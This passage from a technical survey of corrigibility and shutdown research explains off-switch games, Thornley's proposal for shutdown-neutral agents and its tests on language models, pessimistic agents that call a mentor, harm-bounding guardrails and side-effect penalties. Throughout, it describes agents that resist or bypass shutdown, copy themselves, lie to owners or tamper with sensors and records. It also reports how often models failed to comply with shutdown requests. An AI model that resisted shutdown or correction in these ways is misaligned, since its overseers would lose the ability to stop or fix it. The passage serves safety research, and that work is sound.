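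The solvent example shows how a missing feature can prevent a robot from following an order. Suppose the robot's only feature is stain removal, which is 0.9 for solvent, 0.7 for soap and 0 for doing nothing. If the weight on this feature is positive, solvent is best, and if it is negative, doing nothing is best. No weight makes soap the single best action. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot can't follow an order that no set of weights makes optimal, so if the owner orders soap to protect the cat, the robot will use solvent anyway. If the robot also had price as a feature, it could infer that the owner wants soap because it is cheaper. It would misunderstand the owner's reason but still obey, which may explain why extra features are safer than missing ones.

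Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. For each order, it estimates weights from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass, so one that fails too often keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing and just as well when none were. The test is useful because it can detect missing features without identifying them, but it works only when those features affect the human's orders. For example, an owner who doesn't know about the fumes will order solvent, and the robot will pass the test.

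*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can make a robot ignore every order. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action yields either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so no order can change its choice. The robot therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

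Letting the human recommend shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot prefers to continue. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The large loss returns if the robot can bypass the point at which the order takes effect. Carey also tried a simple form of utility indifference, in which shutting down gives the robot the utility it would have expected on reaching that point. The robot accepted shutdown if bypassing the point lowered its utility at all, but not if bypassing it raised its utility slightly, for example by letting it reuse the button's parts.

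Carey notes that trivial changes to the examples would show a wrong prior causing the same failures. A missing outcome is especially hard to correct. If all the robot's hypotheses value solvent between 0 and 1, no order can convince it that the value is −9.1. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes how a system might also lose a concept it once had. An agent that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could discard concepts such as consent or harm, and later corrections about them would look to it like noise or isolated exceptions.

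A human may be unable to correct a robot even when the right outcome is among those the robot considers possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a human and a robot building a shape out of blocks. If the robot initially assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to the wrong shape, no action by the human can stop it from building that shape. This can happen when every good first move for the right shape also suits the wrong one. For example, if the right shape has one good first move and the wrong shape has two, including that one, seeing the move only halves the odds in favour of the wrong shape.

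Milli and colleagues' test can also miss an error in how the robot classifies actions. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one. A robot that doesn't distinguish between using solvent with the window open and with it shut could predict every order correctly and pass the test, then poison the cat by leaving the window shut. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders forever. Carey therefore recommends a small, carefully verified shutdown module that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are wrong. Such a module would let an owner act on a danger that the robot can't represent, but the robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass it.

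### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot learns. If the probability that *u* is 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.99, so a penalty of 0.02 for waiting is enough to make the robot act alone. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot eventually obeys only the orders it would have followed anyway. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

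Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but is unsure of their favourite colour. Such an AI has a reason to ask about colours but no reason to let anyone turn it off, since people want paperclips under every hypothesis it considers. Soares and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that maximizes people's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

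Less deference is harmless if the robot's hypotheses include the truth. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot whose estimates converge to the true weights gains as much as possible from acting independently, so an off switch then adds little. The objection is strongest when the hypotheses exclude the truth, because the robot may become just as confident in the best of its wrong hypotheses. A designer could prevent this by adding a catch-all hypothesis that no evidence can rule out, but the robot would then have to keep asking about routine jobs. Carey argues that full protection would require the robot to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable.

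### Incomplete preferences about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) makes a proposal that doesn't require the robot to be right about what people want. The proposal starts from the difficulty of setting a bonus for shutdown exactly right. If an agent's preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short life and a long one, the slightest improvement to either will make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete, so a small improvement to one option may not make them prefer it to the other. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

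Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it would choose between them at random. This wouldn't make it resist shutdown at random, because in practice each action it could take has some chance of leading to every length. If the agent also satisfies some other conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy, it will be what Thornley calls neutral, meaning that it will never give anything up merely to make one length more likely than another.

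In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 3 clips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 2 clips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 clips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more clip at both lengths.

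The designer doesn't have to list every way the agent might resist shutdown. Lying to the owner, locking the door and copying itself to another computer all use time or energy that the agent could spend on its goal, so a neutral agent won't do them as long as they bring no other benefit. She also doesn't have to get the agent's goal right or foresee why someone might want to stop it. These are major advantages when important outcomes are missing from the model.

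The designer still has to define when a trajectory ends. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't go out of its way to recharge. If a temporary pause doesn't count, neutrality gives the robot no reason to accept one. The argument also requires every action to give some probability to every trajectory length. Thornley expects this of competent agents, because a Bayesian can never raise a probability from zero. This is a good argument against assigning zero to a length the agent has considered, but it doesn't show that the agent has considered every way its trajectory might end.

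Neutrality also doesn't prevent an agent from resisting shutdown when it loses nothing by doing so. Thornley imagines a paperclip maker that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site, and recommends having several ways to shut an agent down. An agent may also create other agents to help it. Exact copies would be neutral too, but other kinds of agents might not be.

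The proposal covers shutdown but not changes to the agent's goal. Suppose the owner wants to add the cat to the robot's reward function while it keeps running. The change doesn't affect the length of the trajectory, so the robot may prefer its old goal and give something up to keep it. The owner could shut the robot down first and then make the change, provided the robot counts the shutdown as the end of its trajectory.

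Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can press a button to lengthen a simple game, giving it time to collect more coins. If the game's possible lengths are known, a neutral agent chooses between the short and long versions at random, however many extra coins the long one offers. Thornley answers worries about usefulness by arguing that neutral agents can still invest for the future. With suitable training, such an agent would give up 1 dollar now to earn 3 dollars later if it were still running. Both points are correct, since an agent can plan well for each possible lifetime without trying to extend its life.

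Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as the theorems suggest. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when told to, and an agent could likewise shut down when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. This is plausible for an agent that can imagine catastrophes and cares about people's wishes. But a robot that considers only the outcomes "clean" and "dirty" can't treat the request as evidence of a catastrophe, because its list of outcomes doesn't include one.

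### Tests of the proposal

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds by reducing their reward each time they repeated a trajectory length. The agents learned to vary the length while still collecting coins effectively. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger learning agents and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results, and in October 2026 they published new experiments on four models with the order randomized.

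Each training prompt in these experiments described a task and asked the model to choose how long it would run before shutdown and how good its work would be. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing each length equally often), models trained with the proposed method scored 0.65 to 0.88 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. The first group still nearly always chose the better work for the length they had picked.

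The models did much less well on neutrality itself. In a typical question, a model writing a legal brief would score 3 if shut down early (65 percent likely) or 9 if shut down late (35 percent). It could spend time on a script that raised the chance of late shutdown to 75 percent but lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because its score would fall by 2 whether shutdown came early or late. According to *Towards shutdownable agents*, the post reporting the new results, the trained models accepted such offers in 66 to 93 percent of answers, 5 to 20 percentage points less than after ordinary training. When the expected gain was small, they accepted in 45 to 73 percent of answers.

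The training therefore moved the models closer to neutrality but left most of them far from it. The questions also stated exactly how each action would affect shutdown, so they didn't test whether neutrality extends to forms of resistance they didn't list. Choosing a later shutdown in a hypothetical question is different from disobeying an order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven current models shutdown requests they could verify during software tasks. Without special training for neutrality, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases on average, depending on the set of tasks, although one model reached 11.7 percent on one set.

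## Theorems on pessimistic agents and asking for help

An off switch helps only after someone notices a problem, and by then the harm may already be done. A more cautious robot would let someone it trusts decide whether to do anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent of this kind. They prove that it will probably never be the first to cause certain events, even if its designers can't describe those events.

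### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent has a list of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then makes each decision as follows:

1. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number below 1 that the designer chooses.
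2. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and it selects the policy whose lowest value is highest. This value is the agent's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates what that policy would earn in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if the result of step 3 exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

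Suppose the cleaning robot considers three world models:

| World model | Probability | Value of always using soap | Value of always using solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent is harmless | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Solvent dulls some floors | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The first use of solvent ends all reward | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

If β is 0.95, the first two models are enough, and the robot uses solvent because solvent's worst value is 0.8. If β is 0.99, the robot must include the third model, which lowers solvent's worst value to 0, so the robot uses soap. An agent that maximized expected value would use solvent, which is worth 0.874 on average.

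When β is 0.99, the robot can still learn about solvent from its mentor. If it draws the first world model and a mentor who always uses solvent, it expects the mentor to earn 0.9, which is 0.2 more than its own pessimistic value. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot calls the mentor one time in ten. If the mentor does use solvent and the rewards continue, the third model is false and the robot drops it.

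Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, while the probability of calling the mentor falls to 0. Both results describe long-run behavior, and neither limits how long the agent will take to reach it.

### The precedent theorem

Let *E* be an event that has never happened, such as the robot using solvent in a room with a cat. Imagine a copy of the true world that behaves identically until *E* happens, after which every reward is 0. Let *w* be the prior probability of the true world model, and let *c* be the prior probability of the copy divided by *w*. The theorem states that

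$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

The mentor may still cause *E*. If the mentor never does, *E* probably never happens.

Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, so that *cw* is 0.00001. The bound reaches 99 percent only if 1 − β is at most 0.01 × 0.00001, so β must be within one ten-millionth of 1. Even a β of 0.99 makes the bound 1 − 1,000, which guarantees nothing.

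The proof has three steps. First, the true model and the copy make the same predictions until *E* happens, so Bayes' rule keeps the copy's probability at *c* times that of the true model. Second, the chance that the true model's probability ever drops to 1/*k* of its prior is at most 1/*k*, for much the same reason that nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet. Setting *k* = *cw*/(1 − β) shows that, with at least the probability in the theorem, the copy's probability stays above 1 − β until *E* happens. Third, the models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability below 1 − β, so the copy must be among those it considers. In the copy, causing *E* is worth 0, so the agent chooses another action whose worst value is above 0, or calls the mentor if there is none.

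A hypothesis that data can't rule out makes a pessimistic agent more careful. Such a hypothesis is dangerous for an agent that stays close to an imitator, because it can let the agent abandon human habits after a new event.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor makes every decision can raise *w* almost to 1. It can't raise *c*, because the copy and the true model fit the mentor's record equally well. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, a *c* of 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about 10 bits to describe. For a 30-bit event, *c* is about one in a billion. The agent is therefore much better protected against simple mistakes than against complicated ones.

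The second step of the proof also covers many events at once, so with the numbers above, there is a 99 percent chance that the agent respects every precedent for which *c* is at least 0.001, including harmless ones. The robot won't use steam until the mentor does, even if steam is safe. The robot may also consider a model in which all reward stops on its thousandth day, whatever it does. On that day the robot's pessimistic value is 0, so it calls the mentor, and it discards the model when the rewards continue. To ensure that such calls eventually stop, Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

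### Who can be unaware

The designer doesn't have to describe *E* or estimate how bad it is, which is an advance over Karni and Vierø's *u*(*x*) and Halpern and colleagues' *v*\*, which require a value for the unknown. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is itself unaware, since both the true world and the copy must be in the agent's hypothesis space. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by including every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. They assume that the true world is within these limits and that *E* is easy enough to recognize from past actions, observations and rewards.

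A designer can choose a vast set of programs without having thought of cats or fumes, so the assumption is easier to meet than a requirement to list every danger. But nobody can run the resulting agent. A practical version would have to leave out most of the models, and the theorem doesn't show which ones can be left out safely. A world that contains a second pessimistic agent may also lie outside the first agent's set of models, just as a world with a second AIXI lies outside the first AIXI's.

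In the solvent example, protection depends on what the robot can observe and what its mentor has done:

| The robot can observe | The mentor has used solvent | Does the theorem protect the cat? |
|---|---|---|
| Which cleaner is in use | Never | Yes, because any use of solvent is unprecedented |
| Which cleaner is in use, and cats | Only in rooms without cats | Yes, because using it near a cat is unprecedented |
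| Which cleaner is in use, but not cats | Only in rooms without cats | No, because both kinds of room look the same |
| Which cleaner is in use, and cats | Near a cat | No, because there is a precedent |

The first row is the most impressive, because nobody needs to know that solvent is poisonous or that the household has a cat. In the third row, the designer has to choose sensors that detect cats without knowing why cats matter. In the last row, a mentor who doesn't know about the fumes may already have used solvent and poisoned the cat. If the reward measures only the floor, the robot will then treat solvent as a proven success.

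A safe mentor must also stay safe in situations that the agent has created. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more, so the agent learns to favour heads. An observer trying to tell whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads eventually becomes 99 percent certain that it is biased. The mentor alone would probably never have caused this. Yet by the precedent theorem, when β is very close to 1, the agent almost never makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually make it. Similarly, if fumes are dangerous only after three cleanings with solvent, a robot could do the first two and then call a mentor who innocently does the third.

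Pessimism might also discourage a robot from holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. The robot's past rewards could fit one model in which reward depends on good camera images and another in which it depends on a satisfied household. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try the photograph to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models assigns the trick no more value than the second model predicts. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and don't consider the matter settled.

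### Bounds on a specified harm

The pessimistic agent is overly cautious because it treats every new event as a possible disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics but singles out one event, harm. A separate Bayesian predictor estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

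They compare the predictor to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. An average of their opinions may hide a warning from the one who is right. The highest estimate on the committee is a safe upper limit, but it gives too much weight to members whose theories fit the evidence badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among theories that remain plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

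$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{plausible theories } i} P(\text{harm}\mid \text{theory } i)$$

at every step and for every action. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the designer wants 99 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0001. The pessimistic agent needed a margin a thousand times smaller because it also had to cover the copy, with its relative weight of 0.001.

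Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that solvent causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fumes are harmless | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fumes are rarely harmful | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Fumes are often harmful | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.3 percent, so a guardrail that used the average would allow solvent. With α = 0.005, the third theory is plausible and the upper limit is 30 percent, so the guardrail blocks solvent. With α = 0.05, only the first two theories are plausible, so the guardrail allows solvent.

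Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper limit on the true chance of harm. They don't say how much data is enough, and they regard the assumption of independent samples as unrealistic. A robot's data, for example, violates it because the robot's actions affect what it sees next.

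They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so a 95 percent guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like the ordinary average. The trade-off was severe even though the simulation satisfied the main assumption, that the true theory is on the list.

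The limit also applies to each action separately. If each of 25 actions has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 percent. A guardrail with a 10 percent threshold would allow all 25.

This approach needs a definition of harm, or at least data about it. If "harm" means damage to the floor, an accurate estimate of the harm from solvent can still leave out the cat. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a predictor could keep several interpretations of an instruction written in ordinary language. "Don't hurt anyone in the household" might then cover the cat even if its author was thinking only of people. This would help if the predictor gave that reading enough weight and also had a theory of how the fumes affect the cat.

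The record of harm can also be wrong. A theory about whether harm occurs and a theory about whether someone records it make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the first recording error. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

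Both the pessimistic agent and the harm bound require one hypothesis to describe the true world exactly. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent's computer. They use an approach from infra-Bayesianism, the theory on which infra-Bayesian physicalism builds. In this approach, a hypothesis can specify some probabilities and give only a range for others. For example, a household robot may have reliable probabilities for how objects move but only ranges for what people will do.

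Formally, a hypothesis *M* assigns to each action *a* a set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over observations. The set is convex, which means that it includes every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution lies in the set on every round. The distribution may change from round to round, even in response to the agent's earlier choices. The agent values an action by the worst case in the set:

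$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$$

where *r*(*a*, *o*) is the reward for taking action *a* and observing *o*. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that natural axioms about preferences imply this way of choosing.

The learner who kept switching between a ¼ and a ¾ chance of heads could instead use the single hypothesis "the chance of heads is between ¼ and ¾". This is true of a fair coin and of a coin whose bias varies within that range. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth at least ¼ under this hypothesis. The hypothesis is less precise, but the learner no longer becomes certain of something false.

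Appel and Kosoy measure how far the agent's total reward falls short of what the best action guarantees under a true hypothesis. For repeated tasks with *H* steps, *S* states and *A* actions, they prove that the shortfall over *T* episodes is at most on the order of *H*√(*S*³*AT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks to zero as *T* grows, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. If several hypotheses are true, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

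In the solvent example, one hypothesis might be that soap earns 0.7 and solvent earns anything from 0 to 0.9. An agent with this hypothesis chooses soap even if nobody has specified the danger. But the theory still assumes a fixed set of possible observations and a fixed reward for each. If the reward depends only on the floor, "solvent earns 0.9 on average" is true even when the solvent poisons the cat, and an agent that considers this hypothesis will learn to use solvent. Infra-Bayesianism thus weakens the assumption that the agent can have the right probabilities, but it doesn't add outcomes that were left out.

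The agent also has to learn which hypotheses are true, and this may mean trying solvent. The bound allows for such experiments because the agent can lose at most 1 per round. The designer still has to supply the hypotheses. For example, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the set of distributions for each action is unknown, but it comes from a known class.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. Updating beliefs is harder for such an agent than for an ordinary Bayesian, because a plan that looks best in the worst case may stop looking best halfway through. To prevent this, the agent keeps track of what it would have earned if it had observed something else. Suppose one of its distributions gave the actual observation a probability of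 0.6, and the agent would have earned 0.5 on average after any other observation. Before a final rescaling, the agent values a continuation worth *v* at 0.6*v* + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6*v* + 0.2. When each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learners in a test with unknown probabilities. This is encouraging, but roughly what one would expect from an agent designed for the worst case. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and the researchers who chose the test knew all the outcomes.

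### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another group of theorems requires no model of the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can do no better than guess. A mentor who knows which is which can solve the problem, but an agent that always asks for help is of little use.

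An earlier model, from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), measures each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks accumulate.

The paper first proves that an agent that asks for help in an ever smaller share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, averaging 1 in 40,000. The safe action in one kind of situation reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks for help only 1,000 times in a million decisions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds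 of situation. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A second assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe in situation *x*, and π(*x*) is the mentor's choice there, then

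$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The right-hand side is a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices. It follows a prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks for help. An agent that relied on the homeland condition would instead treat an unfamiliar situation as average. Learning limits the number of wrong predictions, and asking limits the risk from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls to zero.

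The 2025 theorem extends this to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that gets stuck where rewards are permanently low is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided that. The agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

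As with quantilizers, nobody has to specify the harm, because the algorithm never uses the chances of catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy is in a class the agent knows, so it requires realizability for the mentor rather than for the world. This seems a better assumption when the mentor has simple habits, but those habits must also be safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

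The agent also needs a reliable measure of similarity. A kitchen with a cat asleep in the corner may look almost the same to the robot's camera as the empty kitchen where the mentor recommended solvent. If the robot treats the two as similar, it won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues give a similar example, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. A good description of the situation would place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. The agent doesn't need the description itself, but it must measure distances in it perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. A designer who doesn't know about the fumes has no particular reason to make the detector sensitive to cats. If the robot can't observe the cat at all, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent observes everything relevant.

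The agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. Apart from constants and other factors, the share of decisions on which it asks for help is at most *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million decisions, this bound is about 3 percent with one dimension and 53 percent with ten. With ten dimensions, reducing the bound to 1 percent would take 10⁴⁴ decisions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting with a set of past examples, which could greatly reduce the number of questions.

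### When no mentor is available

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always earns 0. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from it. With *L* = 1, the agent can therefore lose 9.1 only in a situation more than 9.1 away from the familiar one.

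One theorem shows that an agent that always acts on its first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can't safely find out whether acting is good or bad, and it learns nothing by not acting. The proposed algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops acting where experience has shown that acting is harmful. When situations come from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss compared with the best choices falls to zero, although the time needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

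For the cleaning robot, doing nothing means leaving the stain, which is safe enough. The algorithm would keep the robot from using solvent in a very strange room. In a kitchen similar to its familiar one, the robot would try solvent and learn from the result, on the assumption that a small difference between rooms can't cause a large loss. The sleeping cat is a small difference that can cause a large loss, and without a mentor, nobody can warn the robot before it uses the solvent.

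## Simulations of penalties on side effects

A robot without a mentor might still spare the cat if its reward discouraged needless changes to the house. Researchers call a change that is not part of the task a side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two examples: an agent carrying a box should not break the vases in its way, and an agent removing a computer virus should not delete other files. A designer can penalize such mistakes one at a time, but she can't penalize one that she has neither foreseen nor observed. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a single general penalty from the reward:

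$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. A large enough reward outweighs the penalty, so the agent can break eggs to make an omelette but should walk around a vase.

Such a penalty could protect the cat if the robot's state includes the cat's health and the designer has only left it out of the reward function. If the state leaves out the cat, the poisoning changes nothing that the robot can represent. The simulations below all test harms that the reward function omits, in worlds where the agent can observe the thing it harms.

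### Many coarse variables

An early proposal tries to catch disasters through their traces. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its task, *R* measures its impact and μ is a weight. They compare the world in which a signal *X* switches the AI on with the world in which noise blocks the signal. They would describe both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V*_w is the list of values in world *w*, one version of the penalty is

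$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

The variables don't have to matter in themselves. The designer hopes that a powerful AI couldn't transform the world without disturbing some of them. This is a clever response to unawareness, because she lists things that a disaster would probably affect, without having to foresee the disaster itself. In the household, the amount of food left in a bowl could reveal the poisoning even if she had never heard of solvent fumes.

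However, the formula is poor at detecting small disasters. Suppose the list contains the bowl and 30 independent variables, each equally likely to take either of two values. Any complete list of values then has a probability of at most about one in a billion. If the cat is poisoned, the bowl is certain to be full, but no term in the formula changes by more than about one in a billion. *R* becomes large only if the AI forces the world into a few particular configurations. Armstrong and Levinstein were concerned with a superintelligent AI taking over the Earth rather than with household accidents, and they suggest that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

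They also found it hard to choose μ. A designer could start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step, but the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Lost reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

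where *N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. Earlier penalties considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline. They reached their maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states in the set *S*:

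$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Suppose the cleaning robot can always dirty the floor again and can always clean it by trying often enough, but a poisoned cat never recovers. The baseline is doing nothing, and with γ = 1, reachability is 1 for states the robot can reach and 0 for the others.

If the state records only whether the floor is "clean" or "dirty", the robot can reach both states whichever cleaner it uses. The penalty is therefore 0 for both solvent and soap. However large β is, the robot chooses solvent, which scores 0.9, over soap, which scores 0.7.

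If the state also records the cat's health, there are four states:

| State | Reachability after doing nothing | After soap | After solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor, healthy cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dirty floor, healthy cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean floor, poisoned cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty floor, poisoned cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every entry in the last two rows is 1 because a robot that has done no harm could still poison the cat later. Solvent's penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and soap's is 0. With the penalty, solvent is worth 0.9 − 0.5β, so the robot switches to soap if β is above 0.4, although nobody told it that the cat's health matters.

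The size of this penalty does not depend on how bad the harm is. If solvent permanently bleached the doormat instead, and the state included the doormat's condition, the penalty would again be 0.5. If the cat were ill for a day and recovered fully, the penalty with γ = 1 would be 0, because every state would still be reachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback, but people can weight the cat's health correctly only if they know it is at risk.

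### Random auxiliary goals

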